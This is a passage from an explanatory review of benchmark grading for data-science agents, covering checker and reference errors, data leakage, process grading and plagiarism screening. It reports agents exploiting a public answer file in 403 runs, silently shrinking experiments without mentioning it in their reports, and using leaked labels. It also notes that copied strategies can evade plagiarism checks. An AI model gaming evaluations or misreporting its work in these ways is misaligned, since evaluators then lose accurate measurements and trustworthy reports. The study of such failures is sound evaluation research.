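| Agent | Wrong source table or column | 38 | 5.8% |
| Agent | Missing domain knowledge | 16 | 2.4% |
| Agent | Row identifiers built differently | 6 | 0.9% |
| Agent | Mishandled missing values | 4 | 0.6% |
| Benchmark | Checker rejects an equivalent answer (six categories) | 156 | 23.6% |
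| Benchmark | Ambiguous description | 32 | 4.8% |
| Benchmark | Wrong reference | 30 | 4.5% |

The paper calls the 156 columns "evaluation false positives" because the checker raised false alarms. They would usually be called false negatives, because the checker rejected correct work.

To test the classification, three annotators independently sorted a random sample of 50 columns. Fleiss' kappa was 0.851 for whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, and 0.755 for the exact category. But the annotators worked from analyses written by Opus, so their agreement shows that people classify the same diagnosis in the same way, without showing that the diagnosis is right.

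In the paper, 67 of the 81 failed tasks (82.7%) contain at least one error caused by the benchmark. But the agent also made mistakes in 55 of these, so they would have failed anyway. The other 12, or 15% of the failures, failed only because of the benchmark's errors.

### Ambiguous requests and harmless differences

The auditors decided to fix the checker where an answer differed from the reference only in representation, and to leave ambiguous descriptions unchanged. The column of growth rates, with 0.0441 in place of 4.41, differed only in representation. Another column was described as the number of matches each football team won "in the 2010 season", which is ambiguous because football seasons span two calendar years. The agent chose 2009/2010 and the reference corresponds to 2010/2011, so only about 40% of the values agree.

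One way to tell the two apart is to check whether a fixed rule can convert one answer into the other without going back to the data. Multiplying by 100 converts all 178 growth rates, but no rule works for the football column, because the Polish team Ruch Chorzów has 16 wins in the agent's table and 10 in the reference, while another team has 11 in the agent's table and 14 in the reference.

Missing values are harder to classify. When the description doesn't specify how to show them, the audit treats a zero in place of a missing value as a harmless difference. Suppose two of the bicycle chain's shops sold 10 and 20 bicycles and a third sent no figures. Average sales are 15 if the missing value stays missing, and 10 if it becomes a zero. The conversion also can't be reversed, because a zero could mean either that the shop sold nothing or that it failed to report. The paper acknowledges that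 reasonable annotators might draw the line elsewhere.

The auditors kept the 32 ambiguous columns because they think agents should be able to handle vague requests. That is sensible, but this benchmark doesn't test that ability well. The agent can't ask anyone which season is meant, so it gets credit only if it guesses the same season as the person who wrote the reference. A better test would accept either season, as long as the agent states which one it used.

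The auditors removed the 30 columns with wrong references instead of correcting them, because the possible replacements were also doubtful. Opus had proposed new values, and the auditors asked three data engineers to write their own queries without seeing these or the original references. On average, two engineers got the same result for only 57.8% of the columns, and an engineer matched Opus on 36.7%. For six columns, all three engineers got different results.

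One of the removed columns had to mark the posts written by "the most influential user" of a website. The reference marks 56 posts by two users with a reputation of exactly 995, who rank about 306th. It marks none by the user with the highest reputation, 87,393. The request is also ambiguous, but none of its obvious readings produces the reference. A simple match rate would have hidden the problem, because nearly every post gets a zero under any reading. Marking the posts of the user with the highest reputation agrees with the reference on 98.63% of the 91,966 posts.

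### Scores before and after the repairs

The auditors tested how each repair affected SWE-Agent's score. They also applied both repairs to a second agent, which used the same model with a simpler program called ReAct.

| Version of the benchmark | SWE-Agent, tables correct | ReAct, tables correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 (22.66%) | 41 (20.20%) |
| Checker repaired | 61 (30.05%) | Not reported |
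| 30 columns removed | 50 (24.63%) | Not reported |
| Both repairs | 66 (32.51%) | 66 (32.51%) |

Repairing the checker alone adds 15 passing tables, and the other repair alone adds 4. Together they add 20, because one table needed both repairs. The gain is modest given how many columns the benchmark had misgraded, because a table with one repaired column still fails if the agent made a mistake in another. Upgrading the model had added 44 tables, more than twice as many.

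The repairs were based on SWE-Agent's failures, but ReAct gained more from them, 25 tables against SWE-Agent's 20. This is good evidence that the repairs fixed real faults and weren't tailored to one agent. They also removed SWE-Agent's lead of five tables. Both agents now pass 66, but the tie is a coincidence and they don't pass all the same tables.

None of these repairs could have lowered a score, because loosening a comparison can only turn rejections into acceptances, and removing a column only removes a way to fail. If the original checker accepted some wrong columns, the repaired one probably does too.

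The auditors checked the new verdicts on a sample of 50 columns. Three engineers judged whether the agent's values were equivalent to the reference, without knowing the verdict from either version of the checker.

| Verdicts of the two checkers | Columns in the benchmark | Columns sampled | Equivalent according to the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 1,572 | 15 | 15 |
| Only the repaired checker accepts | 156 | 20 | 20 |
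| Both reject | 474 | 15 | 7 |

The middle row strongly supports the repair. The first row is weak evidence that the checker rarely accepts wrong columns, because with only 15 columns the true share of wrong ones could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

The last row is the most surprising. The audit blamed the agent for almost all of those 474 columns, yet the engineers would have accepted 7 of the 15 sampled. However, the paper also states that both checkers disagreed with the engineers on all 15, which is impossible if the checkers rejected all 15 and the engineers rejected 8. If the figure of 7 is right, the repaired checker still rejects roughly 100 to 350 columns that the engineers would accept. The engineers may have been too lenient, or many of the agent's supposed errors may not be errors.

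### Checkers that accept wrong work

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, audited checkers instead of rejected outputs. They were building a system that writes checkers automatically and wanted to know whether the official checkers were good enough to serve as a standard. Their largest code review covered about 43,000 lines of checking programs for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, where every task has its own program.

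A language model read the code and reported 723 possible defects. A second model, given only the code and the report, tried to refute each one. Any doubt counted as a refutation, which left 158 findings. Most of the rejected reports described intended behaviour or exaggerated a flaw, and only 4% misread the code or invented numbers.

| Effect of the defect | Surviving findings |
|---|---|
| Makes the checker too lenient | 91 |
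| Makes the checker too strict | 29 |
| Omits a check that the task requires | 19 |
| Crashes or behaves unpredictably | 14 |
| Gives inconsistent results | 5 |

An omitted check usually lets wrong work through as well, so up to 110 of the findings point towards leniency.

Two of the examples come from data analysis. Survival analysis estimates the time until an event such as a death or, for the bicycle chain, a customer's departure. One checker judged such an analysis by the script's text, without running it, and accepted meaningless survival times. Differential-expression analysis looks for genes whose activity differs between groups of samples. The checker for that task was supposed to measure precision but left out the genes that the agent had wrongly reported, so false discoveries did not lower the score. A third checker, for a data pipeline, compared totals without checking that each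 transaction belonged to the right customer. Other checkers were too strict, such as one that gave no credit for standard syntax.

To test the findings, Zhang and colleagues built example outputs for 70 of them and ran these through the real checkers. The results confirmed 36 findings and refuted 2. One test failed to run, and the other 31 were inconclusive because even the reference solution didn't get full marks in their setup. Of the 82 tasks, 27 have a faulty checker if only confirmed findings are counted, and 62 do if all surviving findings are. Since nearly every conclusive test confirmed the finding, 27 is probably too low.

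The Veritas audit also covered MCP-Atlas, a benchmark whose 500 tasks share one LLM judge. The judge's prompt allows numbers to differ from the reference by up to 5%. In tests, on 100 tasks the judge rejected values that were 4% off, and on 40 it accepted values that were 6% off. It rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference on 47 tasks, and on 72 it changed its verdict when it graded the same input twice. The judge was therefore too strict more often than too lenient, and a short program would have compared the numbers without error.

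An audit of this kind needs outputs that really are wrong. For TB-Science, a set of scientific tasks, Zhang and colleagues created 146 altered versions of the correct results, and the official tests accepted 46. They checked these 46 by hand and found that 41 still met every requirement of the task, while only 5 exposed a defect in the tests. Counting all 46 as wrong acceptances would have overstated the tests' errors about ninefold.

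### What the choice of sample hides

ELT-Bench-Verified makes graders look too strict, while most of the Veritas findings make them look too lenient. The audits examined different benchmarks, but their methods could produce much of this contrast even on the same one. An auditor who reads only rejected outputs can find wrongly rejected work but not wrongly accepted work, and one who feeds wrong outputs to a checker can find only wrongful acceptances.

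The net bias of a score is the share of all outputs wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected, so it depends on both.

Suppose a checker grades 200 of the bicycle chain's sales tables.

| | Correct tables | Wrong tables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Checker rejects | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 95 | 105 | 200 |

The measured score is 50% and the true accuracy is 47.5%. An audit of the rejected tables finds 15 good ones, which raises the score to 57.5%. An audit of the accepted tables finds 20 bad ones, which lowers it to 40%. Either audit alone moves the score further from the true accuracy, even though every correction is right.

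Veritas provides even less information about net bias, because 91 and 29 are counts of flaws in programs, not of outputs. A lenient flaw has no effect on a leaderboard if no agent produces the wrong answers it accepts, while a single strict flaw can reject every correct answer to a question. Testing a checker on wrong outputs is still worthwhile, particularly before developers use it to train agents, because training can push an agent towards the answers that a faulty checker rewards.

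To estimate the net bias, auditors need random samples of both accepted and rejected outputs from each agent, weighted by how common each verdict is. Zheng and Hsu didn't need to sample, because a person labelled all 153 of their agent's outputs.

Audits of failures are common outside data science too. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded failures of agents that operate websites and desktop software and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the checker had rejected good work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. They point out that a sample of failures can't be used to estimate how often checkers accept bad work. Correcting wrong rejections also raises an agent's score more if the agent fails more often. If 10.7% of rejected outputs were good, an agent with a 40% success rate would gain 6.4 points and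 one with an 80% rate would gain 2.1, before any deduction for wrongly accepted work.

### Corrected references and a new ranking

Checking the reference answers directly avoids a bias towards either kind of error. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, did this for benchmarks in which a system turns a question into a database query. The grader runs the system's query and a reference query, then compares the results. If the reference query is wrong, the grader rejects correct queries and accepts those that repeat the reference's mistake.

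A reviewing agent tested the reference queries on the databases, and SQL experts made the final decisions. The audit found errors in 263 of 498 questions from the BIRD benchmark (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%). Both counts include ambiguous questions, which make up about 30% of the faulty ones in BIRD. Others contain plain mistakes, such as a query that swaps latitude and longitude. An earlier human review of the same BIRD questions had found errors in only 161, so a single audit can miss many errors.

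Jin and colleagues then took a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions. The ranking changed considerably. These six systems moved the most among those near the top of either list:

| System | Original rank | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
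| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, while SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. On average, the corrections changed the verdict on 16.4 of a system's answers from wrong to right and on 8.0 from right to wrong. An audit of only the answers originally marked wrong would have found only the first group.

For example, several reference queries counted rows where they should have counted distinct items, as if the bicycle chain counted orders in Lyon and reported them as customers. CHESS counted distinct items and lost credit for it. SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake as the annotators on two of these questions and got credit until the references were corrected.

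A wrong query can also match a correct reference by luck. One query looked for the slowest lap in a motor race but sorted the times as text, which works as long as every lap takes less than ten minutes. Jin and colleagues added an invented lap of just over 11 minutes to the database. Sorted as text, it comes before a two-minute lap because "1" comes before "2", so a query with this flaw now returns the wrong driver. They changed the data in this way for six questions.

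Some of the movement in the ranking comes from clearer questions rather than better grading, because the corrections reworded 19 questions and changed the background information supplied with 17. Many systems also had similar scores. GSR's score rose by 3% in relative terms, but it dropped nine places because others gained more.

The rank correlation between the original and corrected versions is 0.32, but with only 16 systems the true value could be from about −0.2 to 0.7. CHESS's 19-point gain is strong evidence that faulty references can put the wrong system first. The new order is less certain, because a two-point lead on 100 questions is a difference of two answers.

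## Checks of the method behind a correct answer or a high score

A checker with no bugs and a correct reference can still give credit for bad analysis, because a sound method and a faulty one can produce the same output. The query that sorted lap times as text found the right driver as long as every lap took less than ten minutes. An agent asked whether the price rise in Turin reduced repeat orders can be right by answering "yes" without opening a file. A churn model can predict hidden outcomes well by using a column that the bicycle chain won't have when it needs the predictions.

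### Data leakage

The last of these faults is a form of data leakage, which *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines as developing a model with information that would be unavailable for the prediction in question. The paper stresses that this information need not include the outcomes themselves.

Suppose the chain has 100 past customers, half of whom left, and 1,000 yes/no columns that are pure noise. An agent looks for the column that matches the outcome most often. A typical column matches for about 50 customers, give or take 5, but the best of 1,000 will match for about 66. The agent then sets aside 20 customers at random as a test set and uses that column to predict whether they left.

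| Customers the agent used to choose the column | Expected accuracy on the 20 test customers | Accuracy on new customers |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 66% | 50% |
| Only the other 80 | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, the 66 agreements are spread over all 100 customers, so about 13 fall in the test set. A worthless column looks useful on the test set because the test customers' data was used to choose it.

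Scaling can also leak information, but the effect is usually small. Scaling typically means subtracting a column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If three training customers placed 10, 20 and 30 orders and a test customer placed 100, the mean is 20 without the test customer and 40 with it. Including the test customer changes the scaled training data, but the change doesn't depend on whether that customer left. A decision tree would make the same predictions with either scaling.

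*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured how much five kinds of leakage inflate the AUC, averaging over eight datasets, three models and five ways of splitting the data. Scaling on all rows made almost no difference. Three others did:

| Fault | AUC points added | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding on all rows | 2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Feature selection on all rows | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
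| Duplicate rows in the training and test sets | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a customer's town, with the average outcome in that category. If a town's only customer is in the test set, the encoded value is the outcome the model is supposed to predict. The average effects of such leakage are modest but depend heavily on the data. With 1,000 useless columns and 100 rows, for example, feature selection added 16 points to the measured accuracy.

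Another version of the problem can arise with churn data. Because few customers leave, analysts often add artificial leavers by blending pairs of similar real ones. If they do this before splitting the data, an artificial customer in the test set can be nearly identical to a real one in the training set. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a churn benchmark, discusses this mistake and cites a review that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Agents may well have learned the mistake from published code.

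### What a hidden test set exposes

In the example with 1,000 columns, the agent misleads itself, but its inflated 66% accuracy would not raise its score on a benchmark with its own hidden outcomes. The chosen column would be right for about half of the benchmark's customers. The 66% affects the grade only if the grader relies on the agent's own figures, as an LLM judge does when it reads a report without rerunning the code.

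Other kinds of leakage raise the score on hidden outcomes as well.

| Source of the leakage | Effect on the hidden score |
|---|---|
| The agent uses its own validation rows to choose or encode columns | None or harmful |
| Both files contain a column recorded after the outcome | Raises it |
| The same person appears in the benchmark's training and test files | Raises it |
| The language model saw the test outcomes during its training | Can raise it |
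| The agent gets a score for every attempt and keeps the best | Raises it slightly |

The last row covers scores that are high by luck. If an agent could score 20 equally good models on a test set with a standard error of two points, the best result would be about 3.7 points too high on average. Chan and colleagues avoid this in MLE-bench by letting agents check whether a submission file is valid without telling them its score.

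A column recorded after the outcome is harder to deal with. In the churn file, it might be the date the chain refunded a customer's membership. The data for held-out customers would include this column too, and it would predict their departures almost perfectly. But it would be empty for any current customer the chain wanted to keep.

*LeakBench* (2026) tests for this fault in clinical models, where some hospital records become available only after the moment of prediction. The agents with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed its audit. All four locally run language models chose invalid variables. The larger models chose fewer, but even the 14-billion-parameter one chose two. A simple algorithm that keeps adding whichever variable most improves the score made the same mistake. Nobody had told the agents to avoid such variables, so the result shows what happens when accuracy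 is the only goal, not that agents disobey instructions.

How visible leakage is depends on the metric. In one of *LeakBench*'s tests on real data, leakage raised the area under the precision–recall curve by 0.38 but the AUC by only 0.07. A gap like this is expected when outcomes are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 patients die. One model flags 500 patients, including 45 of those who die, and a leaky model flags only 60, also including 45 of those who die. Precision rises from 9% to 75%, but the share of survivors flagged, which the AUC depends on, falls only from 4.6% to 0.2%.

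An agent can also break a benchmark's data rules without invalidating its score on the hidden test. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user repeatedly pressed agents to raise their score on a public evaluation file that included the answers. The experiment covered 34 tasks and 13 agents, and agents exploited the file in 403 runs. Stronger models did so more often, but explicitly telling agents not to use the answers mostly stopped it. Training on the public answers makes an agent's public score meaningless, but its score on a separate hidden set remains valid and may even improve because the agent had more training data.

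### Methodological failures in agents' work

It is less clear how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary data-science work. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) consists of two AI-written summaries of an October 2026 study covering 220 tasks. According to both, most of the agents' solutions contained at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation, even with stronger models or more complex agent software. According to one, leakage was also positively correlated with reported accuracy.

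That correlation would be a serious problem for leaderboards, but its meaning depends on who measured the accuracy, which the summaries don't include. If the agents calculated it themselves, a hidden test set would remove much of the inflation. If it came from hidden outcomes, the leakage was of a kind that a hidden test can't expose. The summaries also give no failure rates, so "most" could mean 51% or 95%, and they omit how the study detected failures and how reliable the detection was. This is much weaker evidence than a study whose verdicts can be checked.

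Two other studies give figures, although their tasks are closer to scientific research. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found circular validation in 69.0% of 800 runs, which covered eight models and 100 tasks. Circular validation means testing a claim against evidence that already assumes it. For example, an agent without churn labels might mark every customer with no orders for 90 days as "left", then report that its model predicts these labels perfectly from order dates.

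*Beyond Execution* (2026) examined 30 attempts to reproduce published experiments and found shortcuts or other departures from the method in 17 of them. For instance, when an experiment was too large for the computer, agents reduced the amount of training without mentioning it in their reports. With only 30 runs, the true rate could be from about 39% to 73%. Many of these departures might be reasonable if the agent disclosed them, since a smaller experiment is often better than none.

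### Questions that agents can answer without the data

To check whether three benchmarks that supply data files test an agent's ability to analyse them, Nie and colleagues gave models questions from the benchmarks without the files. They report the drop in accuracy, which appears to be relative to accuracy with the files.

| Benchmark | Fall in accuracy without the files | Share of accuracy that remains |
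|---|---|---|
| QRData | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| DiscoveryBench | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| InfiAgent-DABench | 86.8% | 13.2% |

The form of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Questions in InfiAgent-DABench often require a calculated number to two decimal places, which is hard to guess. QRData includes multiple-choice questions and questions about cause and effect. A model may be able to answer a causal question from general knowledge, such as that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse.

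In their online summary, Nie and colleagues attribute the correct answers to memorised training data, but their paper lists several possible causes. The experiment can't distinguish memorisation from general knowledge or lucky guesses.

To remove such questions, they ran five leading models without the files and dropped every question that at least three answered correctly. This rule also drops some questions that the models answered correctly by luck. If five models guess independently, at least three will be right on half of all two-option questions and on about 10% of four-option ones. Because the rule removes questions on which the models' usual guess is right, the remaining set favours surprising answers.

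On QRData, filtering lowered every model's accuracy, by up to about 21% relative, and smaller open-weight models lost the most. This doesn't prove that agents ignored the files when they had them, because questions that are easy without the data are probably easy with it too. A more direct test would change the data so that the correct answer changes, then check whether the agent's answer changes to match.

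### Pipelines that work only once

This kind of test already exists for data pipelines. A pipeline's code runs again whenever new data arrive, but most benchmarks run it once and compare the result with a reference. In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari (2026) audited nine data-agent benchmarks. Seven of them, including DA-Code and ELT-Bench, set tasks whose output could meaningfully be rerun, but all seven grade it after a single run on fixed data.

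*ArrivalBench* has 40 tasks in which an agent writes a SQL script that must update a table each time a batch of records arrives. The agent gets up to three turns to pass an ordinary test on fixed data. After it has stopped, the grader runs the saved script on the same records under different delivery schedules. Some records arrive late, twice or out of order, or the script crashes and restarts. The rule is:

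final table under any schedule = table calculated from the complete set of records at once

The right-hand side is the same for every schedule, so a different result means the script handles deliveries incorrectly. The rule doesn't prescribe how the script should work.

In one example, a script records sales that should total 425. Before adding a sale, it checks whether the table already contains it, so it skips a repeat in a later batch. But if a sale of 250 appears twice in the same batch, neither copy is in the table yet, so the script adds both. Revenue becomes 675, which is 59% too high, with no error message.

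Kothari tested eleven models five times on each task. The last column below gives the share of scripts that passed the fixed test but later produced a wrong table without crashing.

| Model | Passed the fixed test | Silently wrong under other schedules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 48.2% |
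| Gemma 4 26B | 99.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 99.2% | 73.7% |
| Codestral | 86.0% | 79.2% |

The fixed test can't distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from Sonnet 5, but the second test shows a large difference. These rates don't estimate how often everyday pipelines fail, because one person wrote all the tasks to expose delivery problems. Four human engineers attempted five of the tasks, and 57.1% of their usable scripts that passed the fixed test were silently wrong. The models' rates on the same tasks ranged from 0% to 68.0%. The human figure comes from only a few scripts, but it suggests that the fault is not unique to language models.

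One objection is that the prompt never warned the agents about late or repeated records. When Kothari added a one-paragraph warning, silent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 fell to zero, so both models could write sound scripts but didn't always do so without the warning. Kothari argues that a competent engineer would anticipate such problems because real requests rarely mention them. That is reasonable here, since the prompt explained that the script would run once per batch on a persistent database.

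The warning had a different effect on Sonnet 5. Its silent failures fell from 48.2% to 10.5%, but its crash rate rose from 9.0% to 37.0%. Its total failure rate fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%. Many of its new scripts set the database to reject duplicates, which stopped the script when a duplicate arrived. A company would usually prefer a crash to a wrong revenue figure because it finds out about a crash immediately, so a benchmark should report crashes and silent failures separately.

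### Rule-breaking and copying in MLE-bench

MLE-bench forbids agents from writing predictions by hand instead of training a model, and from looking up other people's solutions. Rerunning a script won't show whether the agent copied it, so Chan and colleagues inspect the agents' logs and code.

The first check uses GPT-4o mini to search the log of each medal-winning attempt for hand-written predictions, calls to another language model and attempts to access forbidden files. It flagged hand-written predictions in 14.1% of o1-preview's winning attempts and unauthorised access in 11.8% of Llama 3.1's. Human reviewers found that every flag was a false positive. They reviewed only flagged attempts, so their review doesn't show how many violations the tool missed.

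The second check is for plagiarism. A program called Dolos compares the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks from the same competition. It replaces the code with a sequence of generic tokens, so that renaming variables makes no difference, then measures how many 23-token fingerprints the two files share. A similarity above 60% disqualifies the attempt and triggers a human review. None of the winning submissions exceeded that threshold. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could reuse a winner's strategy in new code and score far below the threshold.

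They tested for this subtler kind of copying in two ways. First, they measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition by the probability it gave to the words of the competition page and its most popular discussion posts, and found no correlation between familiarity and performance. Second, they rewrote all 75 task descriptions to disguise their origin, and GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. Given the standard errors, though, the true drop could have been as large as 2.4 points, more than a quarter of the original rate.

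These results apply to GPT-4o and don't rule out memorisation in later models. The earlier GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of Kaggle's Titanic data after seeing the first few. Such checks are still needed, because the Disarray entry on OpenAI's leaderboard was flagged for using leaked test labels.

False alarms are common in this kind of screening. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses a text search to find signs that an agent saw material it shouldn't have. On seven tasks, the search produced 348 hits, and a human reader found no real leaks among them. One cause was the phrase "ground truth", which agents also used for test cases they had made up. Its designers deliberately made the search oversensitive, which is sensible if people read every hit but would unfairly penalize agents if hits lowered scores automatically.

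### Grading the process or testing the result again

These faults are the main reason to grade an agent's process as well as its output. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) keeps its test sets hidden but still audits every transcript, because an agent can raise its score with a method that makes little scientific sense. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers found integrity defects in 114 of the 135 AI-written papers they assessed, which showed the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

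The main objection is that a list of correct steps penalises valid alternatives. BLADE, for instance, gives no credit for a decision that none of its experts made. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents that reused neuroscience data reached correct solutions in different ways, and many of their mistakes looked reasonable and were hard to spot. A list of correct steps could therefore reject some correct solutions and also fail to catch some mistakes.

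A grader of the process must also be able to recognise flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests this by altering published experiments to make them less sound, then asking language models to choose the better design in each of 1,858 pairs of original and altered experiments. Only 2.8% of the altered experiments, or about 52, contain data leakage, so a model could score well overall and still be poor at spotting it.

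A rubric can leave room for valid alternatives by listing what an analysis must not do. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) has such an item for models that predict which employees will leave. The item leaves the choice of model open and scores how the model was tested. An analysis gets 2 points for a clean test on held-out data or by cross-validation, with metrics suited to rare outcomes. It gets 1 point if the test is flawed, for example because preprocessing came before the split, and 0 if there is no held-out test.

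But scaling on all rows, which is usually harmless, gets the same score on this item as choosing features on all rows, which can make noise look predictive. A fairer grader would correct the fault, rerun the code and see how much the result changes. If the accuracy falls from 66% to 50%, the fault was serious. If it stays the same, a small deduction or a warning would be enough.

Rerunning code can also find faults that checking it against a list of steps would miss. Kothari gave some agents a recommended structure for their scripts, which included adding a record only if the table didn't already contain it. Sonnet 5 followed this structure closely and still failed silently 54.4% of the time, always because of duplicates. A judge with a rubric item such as "checks for duplicates before adding records" would probably have given those scripts full marks.

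For predictive models, the equivalent test is to run the saved code on later data, which must be as they stood on the day of the prediction. If the chain exports its customer file after people have left, the refund dates will be filled in and the leaky model will do well again. The model will fail on a file exported beforehand, because that column will be empty. The grader doesn't need to know which column caused the problem.

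Changing the data is one way to test an agent's written findings. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues) proposes two checks that use reasonable perturbations of a dataset to see whether an agent can distinguish signal from noise. A simple version for the bicycle chain would be to shuffle the column that records who left, which breaks any link with price. An agent that runs one test at the 5% significance level should report an effect in about 5% of shuffled files. If it tries ten independent analyses and reports whichever is significant, it will report an effect in about 40% of them. The shuffled files would expose this selective reporting without anyone having to read the code or decide which of the ten analyses was right.

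For repeated runs on new datasets, the agent must leave code that runs without it or, for findings, repeat the whole analysis, which multiplies the computation. The benchmark also needs a way to determine the right answer for each new dataset. *ArrivalBench* can calculate it from the complete records, and a prediction benchmark can wait for the outcomes, but a question with one handwritten reference would need a program to produce a reference for each dataset.

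Some wrong conclusions also hold up no matter how often the analysis is repeated. Suppose a rival shop opened in Turin in the same week that the chain raised its prices. An agent that blames the price rise will find the same pattern in next month's orders, in a random half of the customers and in a file with the records in a different order. Shuffling the outcomes will make the pattern disappear, as it should, because the drop in orders is real. The error is in the explanation, and a reader can find it only by asking what else changed that week.
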